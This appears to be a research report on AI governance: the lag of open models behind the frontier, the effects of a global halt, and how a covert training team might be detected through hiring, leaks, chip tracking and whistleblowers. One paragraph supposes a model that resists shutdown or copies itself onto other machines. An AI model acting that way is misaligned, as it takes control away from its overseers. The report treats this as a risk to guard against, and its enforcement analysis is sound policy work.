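Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives an average lag of four months. Epoch AI found in April that the lag had stayed roughly constant.

The lag is less well established than the agreement between the two figures suggests. In Mozilla's data, the task length that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, which suggests that the trend lines are sensitive to which few models are in the data. Mozilla also finds that the gap resets with every round of releases.

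The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for models from every period, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Developers may also tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so the models do worse on other work. On expert knowledge work, Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 led Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. But Kimi K3 ranked first in building websites when it came out.

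The comparison also includes only released models, so it understates the distance to whatever the leading labs use internally. It provides little evidence of what a small team could train, since larger companies make most of the best open-weight models.

Even so, four months is much shorter than the two to four years in the worked example. As long as companies keep releasing models this close to the frontier, downloading one is the quickest way to pass a fixed threshold. The cost of training matters for abilities that developers refuse to release or governments forbid them to release.

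### Which yardstick fits which harm

In computer security, it matters a great deal whether small teams stay behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Large developers can also run many more copies of their models than a small team can. But somebody still has to repair each flaw and install the update. A hospital that runs old, unpatched software gets little protection from a large developer's better model, so its risk depends on whether small teams can reach the dangerous level, even if they remain far behind the frontier.

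Biological weapons fit the idea of a fixed threshold much better. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very good model for predicting proteins might still not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. Having the better model doesn't help much if designing the agent is easier than treating it. Governments can make these designs harder to use by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, because someone still has to produce the agent before it can harm anyone.

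Some biological tools also need very little compute to train. According to Pilz and colleagues, the first version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP. One H100 could now supply that in three days for about $140. No practical limit on large training runs would cover a tool trained with so little compute.

Another reason for a fixed threshold is that developers might not be able to control a model. A model that resisted shutdown or copied itself onto other machines would be dangerous even if stronger models existed. A leading lab might decide not to deploy its own version because of the danger, but cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful build one. Defenders might not be able to use stronger models against it if those were also hard to control.

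By contrast, where people gain only by beating each other, it is more useful to compare a model with the current frontier than with a fixed level. A trading firm with last year's model usually loses to one with this year's, and a lawyer's outdated model is a disadvantage only if the other side has a better one. Disinformation is in between, because better models can help detect it, but people may already have believed and repeated a false story before it is detected.

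### What a global halt would change

If governments stopped frontier development everywhere, defenders' models would stop improving. A covert team that broke the rules could then keep catching up, however slowly it improved, and might eventually pass the defenders.

Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers can reach the dangerous level. As training got cheaper during a long pause, more developers would be able to reach it. How long the pause could last would therefore depend on whether efficiency research also stopped.

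Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough sense of the difference:

speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI agents. If the world kept all its researchers but had only a tenth of the compute for experiments, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain would become 6^0.35, or about 1.9-fold. The table applies this to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming chips still get 1.3 times cheaper each year.

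| Efficiency research during the halt | Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the cost falls 75-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 6 | 2.1 |
| A tenth of the compute, all of the labor | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| A tenth of the compute and a tenth of the labor | 1.2 | 9.8 |
| Stops completely | 1 | 16.5 |

The numbers are only illustrative, since they depend on the sixfold estimate and on a formula nobody has tested under a ban. A halt that covered only big training runs might hold for two years before small teams could afford to reach the forbidden level, while one that also ended efficiency research might hold for more than a decade. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments favors rules that limit research compute. But such rules would be hard to apply to small experiments, and existing AI agents could replace some of the missing labor.

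A halt could also reduce efficiency gains indirectly, because without larger training runs nobody could confirm or fully use methods that improve efficiency only at large scale. In Davidson's example, though, holding compute constant reduces the gain only from about threefold to 2.5-fold.

Some proposals would keep efficiency research going. backslashN describes one called Plan A, which would make all progress in algorithms public. It assumes that authorities would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use that progress dangerously. Kaplan's disclosure weakens this assumption because it suggests that a dangerous model might need a smaller cluster than the plan's designers thought. Another participant in the discussion inferred that covert projects would be easier and the pause would have to be shorter. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities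 need, which nobody has established.

A halt would also come too late for any dangerous ability that open-weight models already had when it began. If the dangerous level were only slightly beyond those models, a covert team could skip pretraining and try to reach it by training a downloaded model further, much as DeepSeek turned V3 into R1.

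## What traces would a covert team leave in the job market and among its staff?

A team of 30 would leave few traces that investigators could distinguish from the ordinary movement of people between AI companies. The obvious warning signs, such as sudden resignations and very high pay, are already common among AI researchers doing nothing illegal. A team of 300 would find it much harder to stay hidden, mainly because ten times as many people could give it away.

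### How many people could do the work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict both large training runs and research, and estimates how many people inspectors might have to follow. The contributors credited for six leading models, including 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, add up to 2,708. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish such lists, so Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000.

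Probably only hundreds of those people are critical to frontier development. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI lab, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Looser definitions include far more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher later called tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

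If the pool is 30,000 people, a team of 30 would take 0.1% of it and a team of 300 would take 1%. Even if it is 5,000, they would take 0.6% and 6%. But 30 people would be a fifth of Luan's 150. A team repeating a documented recipe could recruit from the wider pool, but one trying to overtake the leaders would probably need several people whose absence colleagues would notice.

A ban would also reduce the number of people willing to do the work. Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the number of willing people fell by the same proportion, a pool of 30,000 would shrink to between 300 and 3,000. A team of 300 would have to recruit at least a tenth of them without approaching too many of the others.

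A covert team could get around part of this problem by hiring beginners. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Chinese labs asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American labs asked for 5.5. Recent graduates would not be on any inspector's list of known experts. The team would still need experienced people to teach them, and DeepSeek had such people.

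### What recruitment reveals

Outsiders can learn a lot from job advertisements. Epoch AI archives those from Anthropic and OpenAI daily. Wu and colleagues learned from Chinese advertisements that ByteDance was still running models on Nvidia chips but wanted people who also knew Chinese chips. They also found DeepSeek hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia, which stood out because 93% of the advertisements that gave a location listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. From 15 OpenAI openings, Denain and Hutcheson could tell that the company was developing a portable device, apparently with a camera and its own AI chip.

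Employers reveal details in job advertisements because vague ones attract the wrong people. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic named specific harms in the titles of some safety jobs for this reason.

A covert team would either not advertise jobs or advertise unremarkable ones through a front company. Job advertisements are therefore more useful for checking on known companies. If a lab had promised to only run its existing models, an opening for a pretraining specialist would be a good reason to inspect it.

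Private recruiting leaves a different trace in the candidates who decline. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, co-founded the start-up Discovery Loop in August 2026. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews before they had an office. By December the company had 43 people, so it had held more than nine interviews per person, though some candidates probably had several. At that ratio, a covert team of 30 would need about 280 interviews. The team could hide its purpose until the last conversation, but every serious candidate who then declined could report it.

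Journalists and analysts also follow researchers from one lab to another. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were more likely to leave for Anthropic than the other way round. Coverage of individual moves is much less complete. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), a software-compiled list that nobody checked, has 33 moves between five labs in 20 months. It probably misses many, since Meta alone had reportedly hired about 50 people from rivals by August 2025. It also leaves out anyone whose destination is unknown, the people an investigator would most want to find.

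### Innocent explanations for the warning signs

| Sign | When it would be informative | Common innocent explanation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | a company that says it has stopped training seeks pretraining specialists | the company is adapting open models | useful for known companies, almost useless for hidden ones |
| Sudden departures | several specialists leave together and name no new employer | a noncompete agreement, a long break or an unannounced start-up | weak for one person, moderate for a group |
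| Unusual pay | a firm with no visible income pays engineers millions | lawful labs and trading firms pay as much | weak now, stronger under a ban |
| Researchers who stop publishing | an academic with a steady output stops without changing jobs | the researcher joined a company that keeps its methods secret | very weak |
| Clusters of former colleagues | together they know data, architecture, chip software and reinforcement learning | they are starting a company | moderate |

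Clusters are probably the best of these signs, because people who have already trained a model together are the most valuable recruits. But they form all the time. Three of xAI's co-founders started Epochal, which teaches AI to forecast events (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Former DeepMind researchers founded Emulate and were seeking up to $700 million for it in September (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

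Secrecy is common among lawful start-ups too. TypeSafe, whose founder helped invent ChatGPT, worked out of public view until September, when it launched its first model (Daws, 2026, *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic*). Mira Murati made no public appearances for 18 months, and was running Thinking Machines for most of that time, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

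After a ban, thousands of researchers might lose their jobs at once, so for some months an unexplained departure would be very weak evidence of a covert team. These signs would then become stronger evidence, because few lawful employers would still be paying millions for people who can run a large training job, and few investors would be funding groups of them.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research. They point to the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar program for AI researchers would leave fewer experts looking for an illegal employer and make those who disappeared easier to spot.

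### Silence in the journals

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and found almost nothing. The leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Flyorov inferred that they were secretly trying to build a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. He was right, although Soviet spies had already reported on the British work.

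Flyorov's inference worked because physicists normally published quickly under their own names, and so many of them stopped at the same time. Frontier AI companies now keep most of their methods secret, so a researcher there who publishes nothing doesn't stand out. A ban would make silence even less informative, since law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing on forbidden topics.

DeepSeek's contributor lists show how many names disappear for ordinary reasons. About 20 of the 150 researchers and engineers listed for V3 are missing from the V4 list sixteen months later. At the same rate, about 670 names would disappear from a pool of 5,000. A covert team of 30 would raise that to 700, so an investigator who checked them all would find that only 4% belonged to the team.

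Reading journals is more useful for finding people who break the rules openly. Scher suggests that some researchers might keep publishing forbidden work for ideological reasons, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already reviews scientific literature as part of its nuclear inspections.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

A project can look normal from outside and still fail because someone talks. Suppose that each of N people has the same yearly chance q of exposing it, on purpose or by accident, and that nobody's behavior affects anyone else's. After T years:

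chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × T)

The term (1 − q) is the chance that one person keeps the secret for one year. The project stays hidden only if all N people keep it in each of the T years, so the exponent is N × T.

If each person has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, a team of 30 has a 45% chance of exposure within two years, and a team of 300 has a chance of more than 99%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, those figures fall to 6% and 45%. Making people ten times as reliable therefore helps about as much as cutting the team to a tenth of its size. The number of people who could expose the project also includes everyone outside the team who knows about it, such as a spouse, a supplier or a former employee.

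AI agents would reduce the chance of exposure only a little. By an earlier rough estimate, they could reduce a team of 100 to about 75. If q is 1%, that would lower the chance of exposure over two years from 87% to 78%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people on the same team have the same managers and hear the same news. A missed payday or an alarming test result could make a dozen of them consider talking in the same week, while everyone on a well-chosen team might stay loyal. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.1% for everyone or 1.9% for everyone, which still averages 1%. The chance of exposure is then about 73% for 300 people, compared with 99% under the simple formula, and 37% for 30 people, compared with 45%. The formula therefore overstates the chance that a large team will be exposed when nobody knows how loyal its members are.

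The risk that someone talks may also change over time, because the least reliable people may talk early or loyal ones may become bitter. The formula assumes that someone who has kept quiet for five years is just as likely to talk as a new recruit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) explicitly makes the same assumption in a similar model.

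### Leak rates from real secrets

The best-known attempt to measure q is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), by the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay secret. He estimated leak rates from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, and flawed forensic work at the FBI.

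Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For low rates, his calculation is close to:

q ≈ ln 2 / (N × T)

Grimes used 500 people and six years for the FBI case, which gave a q of 0.025% a year. PRISM also lasted six years, but he counted all 30,000 NSA employees, most of whom surely didn't know about the program, and got 0.0004%. He chose high headcounts on purpose because they make q smaller, which favors the conspirators.

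The choice matters a great deal for a small team. Only 28 FBI examiners did the microscopic hair analysis at the center of the scandal. If they were the only ones who knew, the same method gives about 0.4% a year, sixteen times the published rate. That rate is probably too high, because the problems went beyond hair analysis and the chemist who exposed them was not one of the 28.

| Yearly chance per person | Basis | Exposure within two years, 30 people | Exposure within two years, 300 people |
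|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | PRISM, counting the whole agency | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.025% | FBI, counting 500 staff | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | assumed | 6% | 45% |
| 0.4% | FBI, counting 28 examiners | 21% | 91% |
| 1% | assumed | 45% | over 99% |

A comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), soon pointed out that Grimes's curves for shrinking groups wrongly allowed the total chance of exposure to fall over time, as if a secret could become unexposed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

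Another objection in the same discussion, that Grimes had too few cases, is harder to answer. Martin Robbins complained that there were only three and that one gave a rate more than 50 times as high as the others. The economist Richard Tol thought three were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Using the lowest was cautious when arguing against huge conspiracies, but would be reckless for a government deciding whether it could rely on leaks.

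The Correspondent also pointed out that people know only about the secrets that came out. Leaving out the secrets that were kept makes q look too high, while Grimes's inflated headcounts make it look too low. Grimes thinks the headcounts have the larger effect, but nobody can count the secrets that are still hidden.

His cases also differ from a covert AI project because the people who knew were mostly public employees who risked their careers by speaking. Members of an illegal AI team would be committing a crime by staying, and a government might reward them for coming forward. That suggests a higher q, although a criminal group could also frighten its staff into silence. A range of 0.1% to 1% seems reasonable, but it is a guess. Across that range, a team of 30 would be more likely than not to keep its secret for two years, while a team of 300 would have roughly even odds at best.

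A leak doesn't always lead to exposure. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI chemist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensic work before the public learned of it. An engineer who reported a covert training project would also need to reach someone who understood the report and had the power to act.

### Magic's two quiet years

Outsiders may know little about a company even when it isn't hiding. The coding start-up Magic had 23 employees in August 2024, and after that it said little about its pretraining until September 2026. It now lists three runs from 2026 that would have broken the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, which forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

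The silence is weak evidence about how well people keep secrets. Magic's employees had no wrongdoing to report, and some may have discussed their work privately. Even with a q of 1%, a group of 23 would have a 63% chance of going two years without a leak.

But Magic's history suggests that a covert team could work openly as a small software company and conceal only what it was training. Its staff would look like employees of an ordinary start-up in the job market. Investigators who knew the company's name, size and founders would still have to find out what it was using its chips for.

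## Do these needs make a covert effort easy to detect or easy to hide?

If governments restricted frontier development, a private team that only repeated a known result would probably be easy to hide. A team that tried to take the lead would probably need hundreds of specialists and tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. Most published plans for enforcing a restriction focus on rival states and known AI companies, so they offer limited guidance on small private teams.

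### What investigators could find

Large sites are the easiest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders could find most sites with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, provided nobody is hiding them. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts day and night, and its cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study, in which software for classifying satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

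Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. New chips should be easier to trace, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced ones and only three companies make the high-speed memory they use.

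Large teams also include many people who could report a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the people credited on three well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 85 of them in core roles. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit others who would know something, such as data center builders and suppliers' staff. Cloud providers and data vendors also learn about their customers' projects. Because researchers usually need to record their ideas and experiments, Scher expects a search would often find written evidence.

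### What investigators would probably miss

The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had 2,048 chips, so it would have drawn only about 2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, employ fewer people and attract less attention. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if its owner is actively hiding it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

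Research can take far fewer chips than a full training run. About half of the training methods in Barnett's study needed eight H100s or fewer. Scher considers eight H100s undetectable in practice, but did not analyze this in detail.

An inspection system could locate nearly all the world's chips and still miss enough for a small team. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a state secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

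But 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for nearly 150 clusters like the one that trained V3, and a small team needs only one. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total.

The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) says that its estimates for covert projects are very uncertain and that the group's staff had different intuitions about them. A reader's comment on the post quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute before an agreement began. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than 700 times the size of V3's cluster. Astral Codex Ten says the agreement would stop working once people could train a dangerous model on hardware an academic could afford.

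### How the proposals would use people as a check

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Interviews work only if people can't lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies don't need the suspect's cooperation, but other countries find it hard to verify what the agencies report. Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator could use a small, carefully vetted group, and that AI could reduce the number of people needed. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months,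 which would exclude many small teams.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about detection. It predicts that whistleblower programs and interviews will be effective, and rates human and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. It also considers tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts with relevant skills. It recommends following chips through the supply chain to find computing power, because secret data centers may be difficult to find.

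Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalog, 17 apply to organizations or chips that inspectors already know about. These include resident auditors, software that reviews a company's code, and checks on what a cluster is training. A covert team would avoid nearly all of these unless it used monitored machines. Eight are aimed mainly at covert projects, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective of them.

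Scher models whistleblower payments on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Paying a percentage works better against rich companies than against small illegal teams. If a court collected $20 million from a covert lab, the informant would get $2 million to $6 million. The lab might have to pay engineers five times Anthropic's average, or about $6 million a year. Governments would probably need to offer fixed rewards and immunity from prosecution instead.

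The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines such programs with strict limits on computing. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside monitored facilities.

Even that limit leaves room for some violations. At the speed assumed throughout, 16 H100s would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days. In about nine and a half months, they could supply as much compute as Magic used for its half-million-dollar base model. They might not have enough memory to train such a model, and Magic hasn't published its recipe. But the example shows why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better recipes make any fixed limit on chips less effective.

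Scher guesses that a ban, if credibly enforced, would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If that is right, investigators would have fewer suspects, though the remaining ones would be unusually determined.

### A violator without a country

Baker and colleagues focus mainly on states that want to cheat, as does *Mechanisms to Verify*. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI organizations that generally obey the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources who may act for ideological reasons. A company created to break the rules, a wealthy individual and a criminal group don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

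A state can guard a secret project's building, punish people who talk about it and keep foreign inspectors out, protections that private groups can't match. Even so, Reuters found out about a prototype chip-making machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. OODA Loop's summary of the Reuters investigation, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, says the machine filled nearly an entire factory floor and was built by former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the field.

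Unlike a state, a private team has no territory, no secrecy law to threaten its staff with and no intelligence service to warn it of an investigation. Police can search its offices with an ordinary warrant. An engineer who wants to report the team can call a local authority, whereas someone exposing a state project might need asylum abroad. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

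Private teams would also be more vulnerable than states to undercover operations, which Scher suggests using to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply one. A state can assign its own scientists and hardware, but a private team has to approach strangers for both, and any of them could be working for the police.

However, private groups are harder to spot than state projects. Intelligence agencies can concentrate on the few countries that could run a major AI program, but there are millions of companies. Treaty inspections may not help much. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, but Scher notes that no government has used this right. And if the local government is corrupt, weak or sympathetic, a private team could gain some of the protection that a state project has.

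The three kinds of private violator would have different problems. A company has a plausible reason to employ engineers and use AI chips, but it also has accountants, investors and staff who may have thought they were joining a lawful business. A wealthy individual can do without investors, but few people could pay for a project on the scale of DeepSeek's, so financial investigators would have a fairly short list of suspects. Criminal groups are practiced at hiding money and intimidating witnesses, but many are already under police surveillance, and few AI researchers would want to work for them. Adapting a downloaded model is much more realistic for them than building a frontier lab.

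### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programs

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is one of the best-documented cases of a private group secretly attempting something that normally takes a state. On March 20, 1995, after about five years of work on chemical and biological weapons, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

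Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and people. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan, roughly two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons programs, set up front companies to buy the raw materials for sarin, and obtained good equipment through ordinary commercial channels. About a dozen people close to the leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the attacks and other serious crimes. Many ordinary members helped, probably often without knowing what they were working on.

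Despite these resources, the biological program failed. Aum made huge quantities of material that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin or anthrax bacteria and sprayed it around Tokyo, but apparently harmed nobody. Bleek thinks the group probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. The program's head had doctoral-level training in virology but lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012) examines these difficulties using accounts from key insiders.

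Aum's chemical program was more successful. Bleek writes that Aum failed every time it tried to assassinate someone with a chemical agent other than sarin, but Japan's Ministry of Justice lists a murder with the nerve agent VX in December 1994.

Richard Danzig, who led the study, explained the difference between the two programs in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011): growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum could buy equipment and recruit educated people, but it could not quickly acquire experience. AI training has a similar divide between applying a documented method and solving problems that nobody has described.

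The police had several chances to discover the programs earlier:

| Date | Warning sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Police arrested three leaders for fraud over land where the cult was building a chemical weapons plant | They didn't learn about the plant; Aum feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities |
| 1993 | Neighbors complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near an Aum building | Police took samples but didn't have them tested until after the subway attack |
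| June 1994 | Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto | Suspicion of Aum grew over the following months |
| January 1, 1995 | A national newspaper reported sarin residue near an Aum site | Aum denied involvement; police had not raided the group by mid-March |

The newspaper was the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, according to FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo. An anonymous document had also circulated, and its writer seemed to know chemistry and the cult's inner workings. In March the police prepared to raid Aum's premises. World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* says that Asahara learned on March 18 that a raid was likely and ordered the subway attack, probably to prevent the raid. Police searched Aum's buildings within two days of the attack.

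Aum's size didn't lead to early detection. Neighbors, journalists and at least one apparent insider had noticed something, but nobody with enough authority put the evidence together and acted in time. This is a serious problem for plans that depend on whistleblowers. A report about an unusual training run would be harder to understand than one about poison gas, so the authorities would need technical experts who could assess it quickly.

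The 1990 arrests also show that enforcement can delay a covert program by accident. Aum shut down its facilities because it wrongly believed the police were about to find them, and it didn't revive its biological program until 1992. Unpredictable inspections might delay a covert team in the same way, even if the inspectors found nothing.

### Where the comparison with Aum fails

Aum's members shared a religion and lived partly under the group's control. The leaders had a disillusioned follower killed when he tried to leave, and members who took part in crimes found it harder to back out. A company that hired 30 engineers would have much less power over them. They would probably be more skilled than Aum's biologists, but also more likely to quit and talk.

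Chemical weapons leave residues, smells and victims, whereas a training run uses electricity and produces heat like any other large computing job. A failed run harms nobody, so outsiders get no warning from early attempts. Engineers can also see within hours or days whether a model is learning. Aum produced tons of biological material without knowing whether it was harmful, but a competent AI team would be unlikely to make an equivalent mistake for so long.

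Aum didn't face a system designed to find private weapons programs. A global AI restriction might include chip tracking, customer checks and rewards for informants, all of which would help investigators. Aum is famous because it attacked people, so its case can't show how often such efforts stay hidden.

### Detection depends on the task

The table assumes that governments have banned the work, track new chips, require cloud companies to identify customers and reward whistleblowers. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above and in earlier sections. The leak figures come from the same simple model as before, in which each person has a 0.1% to 1% chance per year of exposing the project.

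| Task | People | Chips | Main trace | Likelihood of detection within two years | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a known result | 10 to 20 | about 500 to 2,000 for a few months | a chip purchase or cloud contract | low | Many lawful companies use similar clusters, and the methods are public. Leaks would expose a team of 15 with a probability of 3% to 26%. |
| Stay some months behind the leaders | 150 to 300 | several thousand, in continuous use | repeated hiring and chip purchases | moderate to high | The team must keep growing or improving. Leaks would expose 150 people with a probability of 26% to 95%. |
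| Go beyond the leaders | probably several hundred | about 10,000 to 100,000 | the cluster and its power use | high | Sites this large are hard to conceal. Leaks would expose 300 people with a probability of 45% to over 99%. |

The chip numbers for going beyond the leaders are based on a run of around 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months. With 2,000 H100s it would take four years, giving people twice as long to leak as the table assumes. But most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Magic's rapid progress suggests that a very small team might find an unusually efficient training recipe. Such a team might need no more chips than one repeating a known result, so the bottom row of the table is the least certain.

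A halt would also make catching up easier, because a covert team could approach the leaders' last models slowly, with a smaller staff. As training got cheaper, catching up would become more like repeating a known result.

The time available for detection may also be short, since someone who repeats a documented recipe might finish in six months. Under the same model, a team of 15 has only a 1% to 7% chance of exposure through leaks in that period. Once the AI model is trained, its makers can copy it to other machines in hours, and a later raid may not recover every copy. Controls that stop small teams from getting chips are therefore likely to be more useful than methods that find the teams afterward.
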